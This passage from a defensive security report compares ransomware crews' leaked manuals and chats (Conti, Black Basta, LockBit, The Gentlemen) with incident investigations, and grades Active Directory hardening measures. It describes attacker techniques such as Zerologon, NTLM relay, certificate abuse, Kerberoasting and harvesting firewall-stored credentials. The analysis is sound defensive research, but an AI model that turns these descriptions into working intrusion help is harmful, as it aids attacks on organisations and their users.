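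Many of the flaws were in edge devices from companies such as Fortinet, Citrix, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Others were in mail servers, and a dozen were in Windows, including Zerologon, the flaw used in the Conti manual to take over unpatched domain controllers. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) reports that Zerologon came up again in The Gentlemen's chats, more than five years after Microsoft's first fix. The mentions don't prove that either crew found an unpatched domain controller, but intruders may well still be checking for them.

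Patching all 62 flaws would still have left a company open to Black Basta's other methods. Garrity notes that the crew often chose victims because it already had some access to their systems, such as a login for email, a VPN or remote desktop. Some attacks began with password guessing.

### LockBit

LockBit's leaked database comes from the panel that affiliates used to build ransomware for each victim and negotiate payment. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 tables covering 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, with 75 user accounts. LockBit had labelled 62 of the account holders as newbies and four as pentesters. The database also contained invitations to a $777 scheme for low-level affiliates.

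The label reflects only how LockBit ranked people on its own platform, so it doesn't settle whether beginners can take over large companies. A newcomer there could have been an experienced intruder from another crew, and the published analysis does not include a count of how many of the 62 ever broke into anything.

The database is most useful for studying negotiations and money. It held 208 negotiation chats, though victims wrote nothing in many of them. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 of the chats and traced ransom money through 19 Bitcoin addresses. A small part of each payment went straight to long-lived addresses that presumably belonged to LockBit, and most of the rest passed through two very busy collecting addresses.

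The database contains almost nothing about intrusion technique. Castaño and colleagues describe how LockBit's affiliates enter networks and gain administrator rights, but they take that account from earlier literature and from MITRE's catalogue. Affiliates needed the panel to prepare the encryption and collect the ransom, but they did any earlier work with passwords and domain controllers outside it.

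### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen's chats are the smallest collection but the most useful for this question, because the participants discussed intrusions as they carried them out. *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), by Ransom-ISAC, a group of researchers who share information on ransomware, counted 3,366 unique messages in 22 rooms. KELA, a threat-intelligence company, dates the material from 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026.

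Even this small set is hard to count consistently, presumably because some messages appear in more than one exported file. Ransom-ISAC's breakdowns by author and by month both add up to 3,733. By those figures, the administrator, known as zeta88, wrote about half of the messages. Only 69 messages are from November and December, so the leak mostly covers about four months of work.

Ransom-ISAC identified 66 victims, roughly 16% of the more than 400 that the crew had claimed publicly. But only eight of the 66 matched an entry on the leak site, about 2% of the public list, so the 16% only compares the sizes of two groups and doesn't mean that the chats document one in six of the known victims. Some of the other 58 may have paid, and some attacks may have failed. Ransom-ISAC's weakest category of evidence is a firewall's name in the chats, which identifies a target without showing that anyone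 took over its network.

Analysts disagree about what the leak contains. Check Point Research says it includes conversations from the channels INFO, general, TOOLS and PODBOR, which was for choosing targets. Ransom-ISAC lists the same four among at least 15 channels that members mentioned but that are missing from the leak. The two teams may have had different copies, or Check Point Research may have named channels that it knew only from references in other rooms. Neither team explains the difference. If Ransom-ISAC is right, the leak lacks the rooms where members discussed tools and targets most systematically, and members discussed both more often than the surviving messages suggest.

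Researchers also disagree about who hastalamuerte is. Check Point Research thinks he is very likely zeta88. KELA describes him as an apparent access broker whom other members waited for, and Ransom-ISAC says he and zeta88 could be one person or two close partners. If KELA is right, the crew relied more on outsiders for access to networks than Check Point Research's account implies.

To get into networks, the crew concentrated on FortiGate devices, which are firewalls and VPN gateways made by Fortinet. Ransom-ISAC found 98 different FortiGate devices in the crew's target lists. Members claimed to have far more, including some 14,700 already exploited, but nobody has verified that figure. The crew also looked for passwords in search engines for breached data, bought access and used stolen mailbox logins. In January 2026 a member called qbit compared Fortinet with Cisco and recalled that the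 first payout had come through Cisco devices, which suggests the crew could earn money without Fortinet.

Some of the same passwords, containing the crew's own name, appeared on the VPN devices of unrelated victims. Victims are unlikely to have chosen these, so the crew probably set them after gaining control of the devices. Cardiet treats them as an example of how password reuse lets attackers in, but they are better evidence of how the crew kept access than of how it first got in.

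**From the firewall to the directory.** A company's VPN gateway often checks employees' logins against Active Directory, and it needs its own account to do this. Affiliates shared FortiGate configuration files that contained these accounts' passwords in readable form. One target had bought a product to protect powerful accounts, but the login stored in its firewall was still exposed. At Ostrel Pumps, an intruder who copied the gateway's configuration could look up Ingrid, the servers and the service accounts without touching Tomas's laptop. Ostrel could limit the damage by giving the gateway's account only read access to the directory and by changing its password after any break-in at the gateway.

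An affiliate called Wick complained that a victim's network blocked a broad scan after the scan had found only a couple of machines. In April 2026 another affiliate, Kunder, entered a network whose administrators enforced antivirus settings centrally and had blocked remote desktop connections to the domain controller. Kunder still reached a file server with financial documents and deployed ransomware, according to Ransom-ISAC. By 23 April the stolen account Kunder was using had lost some of its rights, and Kunder's access got worse. The chats end a week later, so the final outcome is unknown, but the restrictions may have prevented a takeover of the whole domain.

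### Why mentions do not measure dependence

Ransom-ISAC also counted how often certain names appear in the chats. Fortinet and its devices came up 81 times, including Russian spellings. A free tool that tries logins on many Windows machines came up 32 times, and Mimikatz, the credential dumper from the Conti manual, only three times. Fortinet was therefore mentioned 27 times as often as Mimikatz, which doesn't mean it was 27 times as important to the crew.

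But FortiGate is a product that victims own, and a member can mention it every time a new target comes up, while an experienced intruder can run Mimikatz without telling anyone. Members also had several other programs for taking passwords from Windows machines, including one that, according to Check Point Research, a member called quant maintained personally. Mentions of credential theft are therefore spread across many names, while mentions of Fortinet are counted under one.

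A practice mentioned only three times can still be ordinary, as one investigated case confirms. The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, described an attack that ended with The Gentlemen's ransomware. The intruder used the login tool and Mimikatz, and copied password data from the network.

A mention in the chats also doesn't prove that a crew used something. The internet company Cloudflare checked the web domains in Black Basta's chats and reports in *Black Basta's blunder* that many were never used. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, saw attackers exploiting 23 of the 62 vulnerabilities Garrity had listed, but did not attribute any of this activity to Black Basta. GreyNoise can't track all 62, so the other 39 may have been exploited too.

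The same uncertainty applies to The Gentlemen's favourite Fortinet flaw, which lets an outsider bypass the login on a device's management page. Ransom-ISAC calls it the crew's confirmed primary way in. Its evidence includes a message from zeta88 that a target is vulnerable and exploitation is proceeding, but the message reads more like program output than a colleague's report. Check Point Research saw the crew discuss this flaw and others, but could not confirm that the machines the crew attacked were vulnerable to them. Check Point Research's caution is the more convincing guide to what the crew depended on, though companies with Fortinet devices should install the fix either way.

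Even a complete log of every action would measure only how often intruders did something, not how much they depended on it. Suppose a crew enters 80 of 100 networks through one make of VPN device. If the maker fixed every flaw, the crew might lose access to all 80, or it might enter nearly all of them with bought passwords. To know which, we would need to see what the crew does once the device is no longer vulnerable. The chats offer only glimpses of this, such as qbit's payout from Cisco and Kunder's difficulties in April.

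The chats may also overrepresent networks that were easy to take over. According to KELA, members assessed a potential victim partly by how likely they were to obtain domain administrator rights there. If they passed over well-defended companies, the chats would contain little about the defenses that deterred them.

### 2021 and 2026 compared

The table compares Conti around 2021, as the manual, the chats and CISA's advisory describe it, with The Gentlemen.

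| Stage | Conti, around 2021 | The Gentlemen, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in | Phishing, bought access, exposed VPN devices | Fortinet and Cisco devices, stolen logins, bought access, phishing |
| Controlling machines | Cobalt Strike, remote-support programs | The crew's own control panel, a repurposed investigation tool, tunnels through a cloud service |
| Gaining administrator rights | Stored passwords, memory, Kerberoasting, Windows flaws | Stored passwords, memory, NTLM relay, certificate abuse, backup servers |
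| Taking all password hashes | Copying them from a domain controller | Copying them from a domain controller or its backup |
| Disabling recovery | Finding storage devices and backups | The same, plus the hosts that run virtual machines |
| Removing data | Rclone and Mega | Rclone, the crew's own storage server and Mega |

The control software changed most visibly. Black Basta's lead programmer spent two years writing a replacement for Cobalt Strike, according to Cardiet, although Garrity still found Cobalt Strike among the tools the crew discussed. The Gentlemen built their own panel and also used Velociraptor, a legitimate program that defenders use to investigate break-ins. By 2026, a company would have gained less from being able to recognise Cobalt Strike. But intruders' needs had changed little, because control software still has to run on the victim's machine and connect to the outside.

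NTLM relay and certificate abuse matter more to defenders. In an NTLM relay attack, the intruder gets a Windows machine to log in to a computer they control and passes the login to another server, which lets them in as the victim. This works only if that server doesn't check that the NTLM login belongs to the connection it arrives on. Microsoft provides settings that add the check. Check Point Research saw output from scans that The Gentlemen had run across whole domains to find servers without this check.

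Certificate abuse exploits a Windows service that issues digital certificates, which people and machines can use instead of a password to log in. If the service is configured to let applicants choose whose name goes on a certificate, an intruder with an ordinary employee's account may be able to get one in a domain administrator's name. The Gentlemen shared a tool that checks the service for 17 known types of faulty configuration.

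Suppose Ostrel had fixed every weakness covered in the 2021 manual. It has patched its domain controllers, given svc-backup a long random password, and moved Ingrid's administrative work to a separate machine. An intruder with Tomas's password could still become a domain administrator if Ostrel also runs a badly configured certificate service.

The evidence is less clear on how much the use of these two methods grew. The published analyses of the manual describe neither, while The Gentlemen discussed both regularly. But the manual was for junior members and drew on older texts, so Conti's better intruders may already have used both methods. The 2026 chats come from a small group of experienced people, so some of the difference may reflect who was writing.

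Other conditions persisted. Both crews looked for internet-facing devices with flaws or weak logins, reused stolen credentials, and copied the domain's password database. *Ungentlemanly behavior* found that The Gentlemen's affiliates relied on stolen credentials in Sophos' own cases. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis (Part 2)* (2026) found, in a second batch of leaked files, a record of a July 2025 backup of one victim's domain controller that had captured the password database.

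That find shows that an intruder can exploit reachable backups by reading them as well as by deleting them, the risk companies usually think of. A backup of a domain controller contains every account's password hash, so anyone who can read it may not need to break into the domain controller. Check Point Research also saw The Gentlemen discussing ways to go from a misconfigured backup server to domain administrator rights. Ostrel's backup server runs under a domain administrator account, so it would be open to that kind of attack.

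Cardiet concludes that the leaks show "almost no change" in how crews get in, move and steal. Cardiet also concludes that companies need to detect more, and works for Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting intruders. That interest is a reason to check the evidence, though it does not make Cardiet wrong.

Cardiet lists five security gaps that supposedly appear in all four leaks:

- logins at edge devices
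- passwords stored in browsers
- copied domain databases
- poorly monitored Linux machines and virtual-machine hosts
- data theft with Rclone and Mega

The LockBit database contains little about intrusion, so it can't support most of this list, and Cardiet cites nothing from it under any of the five headings. Attacks on virtual-machine hosts appear among both the things that changed and the things that did not. One example of poor monitoring at victims is The Gentlemen's own storage server. Cardiet says the server held 127 terabytes of stolen data, but Ransom-ISAC's report gives that figure as the combined capacity of its disks.

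For three of the five gaps, the manual provides better support than the article does. It instructs affiliates to take logins from browsers, copy the hashes from a domain controller and send files to Mega with Rclone, as The Gentlemen did five years later. This supports a narrower version of Cardiet's claim, that crews in 2021 and 2026 needed much the same things from a victim: a way in from the internet, credentials with broad rights, and backups within reach. But the specific faults that gave them those credentials changed, and defenders have to repair those faults.

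### Learning from other crews' leaks

The Gentlemen used Black Basta's leaked chats as a guide. KELA found members sharing screenshots of the chats and trying to work out whether the older crew had sent its phishing emails from outside the victim company or had first taken over company mailboxes, so that the emails came from a real colleague. The screenshots also showed that once Black Basta had a stolen mailbox login, its members looked up the company's revenue, found its internet-facing systems and tried the login there.

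That routine depends on a password that works in more than one place, and on systems that don't require a second factor. Black Basta had written it down only for its own members, but after February 2025 any criminal who could read Russian could learn from it. Check Point Research also saw The Gentlemen discuss copying Black Basta's efforts to obtain other companies' code-signing certificates, which make malware look like legitimate software. The chats don't show how much of this worked for them.

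Ransom-ISAC interprets some of the same material differently, and judges with moderate to high confidence that The Gentlemen are a successor to Black Basta, founded by former members. One of its main arguments is that the crew had screenshots from Black Basta's private chat server, dated September to November 2023. It concludes that the crew must have had access to the server or received the logs from somebody who did.

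But Black Basta's chats had been public since February 2025, and the leaked logs begin in September 2023. Cloudflare says the leaked file was called bestflowers.json, which closely resembles the server name in the screenshots. The Gentlemen could have downloaded that file. That possibility also weakens the argument based on Tinker, a negotiator whose name appears in the leaks of Conti, Black Basta and The Gentlemen. In The Gentlemen's leak, Ransom-ISAC found the name in the screenshots of the old chats, and Tinker is not among the nine accounts that wrote messages.

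Ransom-ISAC has other evidence, including a screenshot in which someone mentions working on targets supplied by a man Ransom-ISAC identifies as Black Basta's leader. Former members may well have joined The Gentlemen, which would be enough to explain the similar methods. If The Gentlemen instead learned the methods from a leak, they can spread to people who never worked with Black Basta.

After Black Basta's chats leaked, a researcher at the security company Trellix told Communications of the ACM that the crew would struggle to keep using its techniques, tools, hosting and payment addresses without investigators recognising them. Black Basta did disappear, though internal conflicts had already weakened it. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that after the Gentlemen crew's own leak, its administrators rebuilt their servers, improved the ransomware and resumed normal work.

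Exposure hurts a crew most when it reveals things the crew owns, such as its servers, payment addresses and custom programs. The routine with the stolen mailbox needed hardly any of these, so another crew could adopt it as long as companies still had reused passwords and login pages without a second factor.

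## Incident investigations: whether intrusions matched the manual

Investigators can compare the Conti manual with what an intruder left on the victim's machines, such as logs, programs and antivirus alerts. Attacks from before the manual leaked on 5 August 2021 are the most useful for this. Later intruders could have learned its methods from the leak, so a match is weaker evidence of what Conti taught its own people.

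### Cisco Talos's cases

Cisco Talos compared the manual with ransomware incidents its own responders had handled. The incidents matched the manual most closely in the accounts intruders used. In at least one Conti case, the responders concluded with high confidence that the intruder potentially had access to every account in the victim's Active Directory. The intruder had used administrator and IT accounts, which the manual tells affiliates to look for.

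The evidence on Zerologon is less direct. In the second quarter of 2021, Cisco Talos saw an intruder exploit the flaw to impersonate a domain controller, but that case involved Ryuk, an older ransomware program that some researchers consider Conti's predecessor. Intruders using Ryuk had been exploiting the flaw since September 2020, a month after Microsoft's first fix, so the shortest route in the manual had been in use for almost a year when the manual leaked.

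The cases differed from the manual mainly in the tools. Intruders typically used scripts to switch off Microsoft's antivirus, while the manual describes a slower method by hand that requires the same administrator rights. GMER, which the manual suggests as an alternative, appeared in at least one Conti case. The responders had not seen SharpChrome or SeatBelt (which collects information about a machine) in their ransomware cases, and they did not commonly see SharpView or Armitage (which launches exploits). Intruders may still have carried out those steps, since other programs can do the same jobs.

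Cisco Talos does not say how many Conti cases it compared. "At least one" may mean exactly one, so the comparison shows that some intruders worked this way, but not how many.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

The most detailed public account of a Conti attack is *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review by the consulting firm PwC. The board of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, commissioned the review. The HSE had about 4,000 locations, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. PwC interviewed more than 190 people but relied on the HSE's incident-response firm for the forensic findings, without re-examining the evidence. The published version also omits some technical names.

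The attack began with a phishing email on 16 March 2021. Two days later the recipient opened the attached Excel file, which infected the workstation. On 23 March the intruder set up access that would survive a restart. On 31 March the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on the machine, but it was set only to record threats, so it let both run.

The responders found no significant activity over the next five weeks. They attributed the phishing to one group and the later work to another, and the manual begins at the same kind of handover. A wait for the second group to take over might explain the gap, though PwC doesn't say so.

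On 7 May the intruder installed more malware, surveyed Active Directory, broke into HSE servers and, as far as the responders could tell, used highly privileged accounts for the first time. The intruder may have stolen some of the credentials in March, when Mimikatz ran. Over the next five days the intruder moved into seven hospitals. On 12 and 13 May they opened files, packed some into archives and visited a file-sharing site. At about one in the morning on 14 May they ran the ransomware at the HSE and six of the hospitals.

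The responders later found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations across 15 domains. The true totals were probably higher, because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them.

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, gives 57 days from infection to detection at the Health Service Executive (HSE), against an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service. The first comparison makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the HSE detected the attack when the ransomware ran, on a date the intruder had chosen.

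The HSE had several chances to stop the attack in its last week. On 7 May its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers, but staff didn't notice until their security supplier emailed them on 12 and 13 May. The second email listed unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The security team responded by asking colleagues to restart the servers.

On 10 May, a hospital that PwC calls Hospital C asked its own supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts. The supplier answered that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat and the risk was low, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. On 12 May, Hospital A warned the HSE of an attack that seemed to come from the HSE's network. The HSE investigated the next day and wrongly concluded that the attack came from Hospital A. Nobody at the HSE connected this warning with the supplier's emails.

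The same intruder also reached Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health, but they responded differently from the HSE. Hospital A called in responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The department installed EDR software on most of its systems, which blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded similarly.

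**Weaknesses.** The national health network was flat, with few internal barriers between organisations. Many of its Active Directory domains also had two-way trusts, which let accounts in one domain use systems in another. Ostrel Pumps has only one domain, but at the HSE an intruder who controlled one domain could use it to get into others.

Patching was poor, and between 30,000 and 40,000 workstations still ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had ended standard support in January 2020. The antivirus software on the first infected workstation had not been updated for more than a year. The HSE had the equivalent of about 15 full-time security staff, two of them students. PwC checked the organisation against 28 controls that it considers most effective against human-operated ransomware and found high-risk gaps in 25. The board had heard about several of these weaknesses in November 2020, including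 accounts with excessive privileges.

The table compares the conditions that the manual's steps require with the evidence from Ireland.

| Condition | Evidence in the Irish case |
| --- | --- |
| A valid account and a readable directory | Present: the intruder surveyed Active Directory on 7 May |
| Useful credentials in a machine's memory | Likely: Mimikatz ran on the first workstation, but nobody has publicly traced the administrator accounts to it |
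| A service account with a guessable password | No evidence either way |
| Predictable passwords and no effective lockout | Unclear: many logins failed at Hospital A |
| A reachable machine without a patch | Present at two hospitals |
| Servers that accept the account, and a path to them | Present: a flat network and domains that trusted each other |
| Security software that an administrator can stop | Hardly needed: on the HSE's servers the antivirus software only recorded threats |
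| Uploads to outside storage | Likely: the intruder reached a file-sharing site, and stolen data appeared online |
| Administrator rights over most machines | Present: at least 28 accounts with control of one or more domains |
| Backups within reach | Partly present: the ransomware encrypted some of the online backups |

PwC lists 33 stolen privileged accounts. Twenty-six were domain administrator accounts, and two were enterprise administrator accounts, which can normally administer a whole group of linked domains.

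Hospital A also provides a rare record of an intruder switching methods. After numerous failed logins on 11 May, the intruder probably exploited an unpatched flaw to get into the domain. PwC says the flaw was well publicised and had the maximum severity score of 10, but the published version of its report leaves out the name. It could be Zerologon, which has the same score, but this is only a guess.

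The case strongly supports the late steps of the manual. The intruder had administrator accounts in many domains, a way to reach the servers, and some of the backups. There is much less evidence about how the intruder got those accounts, and Kerberoasting may or may not have played a part.

The HSE's recovery also depended on luck. It copied backups to offline tape only periodically, so it would probably have lost a significant amount of data without the attackers' decryption key. The attackers released the key on 20 May, although the government had said that it would not pay. Even with a working key, the HSE took until 21 September to recover all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

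### How quickly other Conti intrusions moved

Other intruders were much faster. The DFIR Report's *BazarLoader to Conti Ransomware in 32 Hours* (2021) describes an attack from July 2021, just before the leak. The intruder started with BazarLoader, malware that ransomware crews often used to get into a network, then used Cobalt Strike, and encrypted machines across the whole domain within 32 hours.

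The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* describes a five-day attack in August in which people were working inside the network within two hours. They explored it with ordinary Windows commands and a program for finding shared folders, controlled machines with Cobalt Strike, and spread using Windows' built-in remote administration. The DFIR Report noticed that tools and tasks tended to match across Conti cases and suggested that the leaked manual might explain this. The July case had followed the same pattern before the leak, so Conti's own training, or habits shared by many intruders, must explain at least some of the resemblance.

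Sophos investigated another Conti attack, which IT World Canada, a technology news site, retold day by day. The intruder copied spreadsheets whose names suggested they contained passwords, much as the manual advises. On the fourth day, they put Cobalt Strike on nearly 300 machines and released the ransomware 40 minutes later. Machines running Sophos' software blocked it, but the others were unprotected. The victim had usable backups and was running most of its systems again in less than 24 hours.

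At the HSE, only seven of the 57 days passed between the first known use of privileged accounts and the encryption. Waiting therefore accounts for part of the large differences in total time. Once an intruder was actively working on the network, defenders in these four cases had between about a day and a week to respond.

### The US government's advisory

CISA, the FBI and the NSA published their advisory on Conti in September 2021, seven weeks after the leak. By then CISA and the FBI had observed more than 400 attacks with the ransomware, and an update in February 2022 raised the count of reported attacks to more than 1,000. The advisory has many cases behind it, but parts of it come from the manual itself, so those parts are not independent evidence that intrusions matched the manual.

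The clearest example is the passage on EternalBlue, PrintNightmare and Zerologon, which CISA attributes to the leaked "playbook". The advisory links to the Cisco Talos translation. CISA also cites a news article about the same leak for the claim that Conti used legitimate remote-support software to keep access. The four Cobalt Strike server addresses come from the leaked files too, so they are weaker evidence that the manual is genuine than they first appear. In their own cases, CISA and the FBI had seen different addresses for different victims.

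Other parts of the advisory do rest on investigations. CISA and the FBI had observed Conti's people using RouterScan against routers, cameras and network storage devices, as the manual teaches. The advisory also reports Kerberoasting and the use of Mimikatz without citing the leak, so those findings probably come from investigations too, although the wording leaves some doubt.

The manual, the translation and the advisory all go back to the same files, so they count as one piece of evidence that Conti exploited Zerologon. The independent evidence is the Ryuk case and, if the guess about the omitted name is right, the two Irish hospitals.

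### Ransomware cases in 2025

Newer figures come from *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the ransomware incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2025. It excluded attacks that involved only data theft. The victims were on four continents and in nearly every industry.

| Practice | Share of incidents, 2025 | Earlier share |
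| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in through an exploited flaw, confirmed or suspected | One third | Not given |
| Getting in with stolen credentials | 21% of those with a known way in | Higher, but not given |
| Moving between machines by remote desktop | About 85% | Not given |
| Scanning the network with public tools | About 50% | Similar in 2024 |
| Taking credentials from Veeam, a backup product | About 10% | Similar in 2024 |
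| Mimikatz | About 18% | 20% in 2024 |
| Any remote-support program | About 24% | 40% in 2023 |
| AnyDesk | 10% | About 31% in 2023 |
| Cobalt Strike | About 2% | About 60% in 2021 |
| Rclone | About 23% | About 16% in 2024 |

Sadayappan and colleagues do not state how many incidents they analysed. A share of about 2% requires at least 40 or so incidents, but there could have been hundreds. Small changes therefore mean little. If Mandiant handled 100 incidents each year, the decline in Mimikatz use amounts to two cases. But the fall in Cobalt Strike use from 60% to 2% is far too large to be chance.

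The manual's tools have become outdated much faster than the conditions it relied on. Intruders still moved through networks using accounts they had stolen or created, and they frequently copied the domain's password database. Most of the flaws that let them in were in VPN gateways and firewalls, and most had been public since before 2025. In one case the intruder probably found a readable password in a SonicWall device. An administrator account used the same password, which gave the intruder control of the domain. In another case, the intruders encrypted more than 200 machines with BitLocker, the disk encryption that comes with Windows, so an intruder with administrator rights on enough machines doesn't need separate ransomware.

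Sadayappan and colleagues list Kerberoasting and certificate abuse among the methods that intruders used in 2025, but give no rates. *BlackSuit Continues Social Engineering Attacks in Wake of Black Basta’s Internal Conflict* (2025), from Rapid7, another security company, says that intruders "commonly attempted" both in the attacks it describes, but doesn't say in how many cases or how often the attempts worked. Investigators confirm that intruders still use these techniques, but don't give defenders a way to rank them.

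The attacks Rapid7 reported started with a flood of emails to an employee. Someone then called or messaged, pretended to be the employer's help desk, and asked for remote access to fix the problem. Mandiant saw almost nothing like this in its ransomware incidents, and no voice phishing. The difference may be because Rapid7 counts early-stage attempts, including malicious chat requests, while every case in Mandiant's analysis ended with ransomware.

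**Reaching Active Directory.** Rapid7 also recovered logs of commands that intruders had sent to infected machines through a cloud drive, which kept a history. In one published extract, the intruder asked Active Directory for a list of the domain's computers about half an hour after the first command shown, and in another after almost two hours. These are only two machines, and reading the directory doesn't give an intruder control of it. But the timing is consistent with the Irish case, where the survey of the directory and the first known use of privileged accounts happened on the same day. Logs from other machines had gaps of roughly four to 12 days after the intruder stole the user's password. Rapid7 thinks the intruder may have been selling the access to somebody else in those cases.

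### Intrusions that never reach the statistics

The 2025 figures describe attacks that went well for the intruder, because Mandiant's analysis includes an incident only if somebody deployed ransomware. If a company's VPN required a second factor and the intruder gave up, nobody called Mandiant. The callers that Rapid7 tracked tried several remote-access programs on an employee's computer. If none of them worked, the callers might hang up and go on to the next target, and most of the companies they left would have no incident to investigate.

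Companies that intruders entered but failed to take over seldom hire incident responders, which makes it hard to judge how much any weakness matters. Suppose responders find a guessable service account password at 60 of 80 ransomware victims. If three-quarters of all companies have such a password, the victims are no more likely to have one than anyone else. Responders would have to look at the failed intrusions too to tell whether the password made a difference.

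The timing figures have a similar problem because they leave out attacks that were stopped before encryption. Slow intruders give victims more time to notice them, so completed attacks may be faster than attempted ones. The HSE is an exception because its staff failed to act on the alerts, so even a slow intruder could finish.

Outside investigations are expensive, which also affects who appears in the data. A company of Ostrel's size might rebuild its servers from backups, or pay, and never find out how the intruder got in. Sadayappan and colleagues caution that their incidents are only a sample of worldwide activity. They also find that crews have been shifting towards smaller organisations, so the cases that responders miss may be a growing share of the total. Sophos' 2026 survey avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on victims hiring a responder, but it too covers only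 organisations hit by ransomware, and respondents may not know how the attack started.

Even in the cases responders see, some of the evidence is gone. Intruders often delete logs, and in Ireland the ransomware encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, and nobody could recover it. The shares for individual tools are therefore minimums. Mandiant found Mimikatz in at least 18% of its incidents, but that figure excludes intruders who used another program to take passwords from memory.

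The Irish review is unusual because it covers both failed and successful attacks by the same intruder in the same week. At Hospital A, the intruder had an unpatched flaw to exploit and control of privileged accounts, which is much of what the manual requires. Hospital A escaped encryption because its staff called in responders the day after the break-in and reset the passwords.

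## Which hardening measures would have broken the procedures

A hardening measure breaks a procedure only if it removes something that every remaining route depends on. At Ostrel Pumps, an intruder who has logged in with the former contractor's account can gain domain administrator rights by at least three routes.

| Route | Conditions it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Guess the svc-backup password | A guessable password, and svc-backup being a domain administrator |
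| Move from laptop to laptop | Administrator rights on one laptop, the shared local password, open connections between laptops, and Ingrid's credentials on one of them |
| Take over the backup server | A way to control that server, and svc-backup running there as a domain administrator |

If Ingrid replaces the 2017 password, she closes the first route but leaves the other two open. If she instead removes svc-backup from the domain administrators, an intruder can no longer take over the domain by guessing that account's password or by taking over the backup server. The backup program only has to copy two servers, so it doesn't need those rights. The laptop route would still be open, but she can close it by removing any one of its four conditions. Those two changes together would close all three routes, whereas a new svc-backup password and a firewall between the laptops would leave the route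 through the backup server open.

This reasoning covers only the routes somebody has thought of. Ostrel may also run a badly configured certificate service, which would let an intruder bypass everything in the table. Intruders sometimes come to understand a company's Active Directory better than the company does, according to the guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its allies.

Measures also differ in how reliably they stop an intruder. Some remove a condition the step depends on, so it fails however skilled the intruder is. Others make the step harder, but it still works for someone with more time, money or ability. The weakest only make the step visible, which helps if somebody is watching. In Ireland, the health service's antivirus alerts went unnoticed for days.

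A measure's grade depends on which step of the procedure it is meant to stop. A random service password prevents Kerberoasting, which needs a password weak enough to crack, but it doesn't protect credentials in memory. The grade also depends on whether the intruder can undo the measure. Check Point Research describes The Gentlemen relaxing security settings once they had elevated rights, so a setting that any administrator can reverse has to stop intruders before they gain those rights.

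### Three routes and a shared step: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An intruder has three independent routes to a first administrator account, and the chances that they are open are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that all three are closed is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one is open is 0.88. Whichever route the intruder uses, they then have to get from that account to the rest of the network, which succeeds with a chance of 0.9. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

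| Defender's change | Intruder who knows only the first route | Intruder who tries all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Close the first route | 0 | 0.63 |
| Close the first two routes | 0 | 0.36 |
| Harden the shared step from 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Closing the first route completely stops the less capable intruder, who has no other, but reduces the more capable intruder's chances by only about a fifth. Hardening the step that the routes share works slightly less well against the less capable intruder and far better against the more capable one. A company that checks a repair by repeating last year's attack learns only how the repair works against the intruder with one route. A test that gives an AI agent a single procedure to follow has the same limitation.

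Real routes are seldom independent, because the same neglect tends to open several of them. Suppose half of all networks are neglected, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that each route is open, and the other half are well kept, with chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are the same as before, but an intruder who tries every route now succeeds against 67% of networks instead of 79%, because the open routes are concentrated in the same networks. Closing the first route everywhere helps neglected networks less, cutting the intruder's chance of success from 0.89 to 0.85, compared with a cut from 0.45 to 0.25 at well-kept ones.

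Even if we don't know how the routes are related, the chance that at least one is open is between 0.6, if the others are open only where the first is, and 1. The whole attack then has a 0.54 to 0.90 chance of success. Closing the first route lowers that range to 0.45 to 0.81, while hardening the shared step instead lowers it to 0.12 to 0.20, so hardening the shared step is the better choice however the routes are related. This assumes that the shared step is equally hard for everyone, but an intruder good enough to find a second route may also be better than average at getting past the hardened step.

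Monitoring increases the benefit of closing each route. The example so far assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the intruder. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 0.3 chance that somebody notices and throws the intruder out, and that the intruder starts with the most promising route. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.70, and closing the first route lowers this to 0.40. Without monitoring, the probability after closing that route would be 0.63.

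### Dependencies and the measures that address them

The main government guidance on Active Directory is still the Australian-led guide, which ASD's ACSC first published in September 2024. It covers 17 techniques. Its information on Windows' default settings is partly out of date because Microsoft changed several of them in 2026. The table covers the dependencies found in the leaks and investigations, and includes some measures that are not in the guide.

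| Dependency | Measure | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A domain controller with a critical flaw | Install the patch | Removes it |
| A guessable service account password | Managed account, or a long random password | Removes it |
| Service tickets in a weak cipher | Retire the cipher | Raises the cost |
| Passwords in files and browsers | Password manager, regular searches | Raises the cost |
| A shared local administrator password | A different password on each machine | Removes it |
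| Powerful accounts used on ordinary machines | Separate accounts and machines for administration | Removes it, if nobody makes exceptions |
| Readable credentials in memory | Credential Guard, LSA protection | Removes it for some credentials |
| Open connections between workstations | Firewall rules | Removes that path |
| Servers that accept relayed logins | Required signing and channel binding | Removes it, server by server |
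| VPN logins with only a password | A second factor | Removes it for stolen passwords |
| Security software that an administrator can stop | Tamper protection | Raises the cost |
| Freedom to run any remote-support program | A list of approved programs | Raises the cost and makes misuse visible |
| Backups that a domain administrator can delete | Isolated copies that nobody can alter | Removes it |

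### Domain controllers, service accounts and passwords

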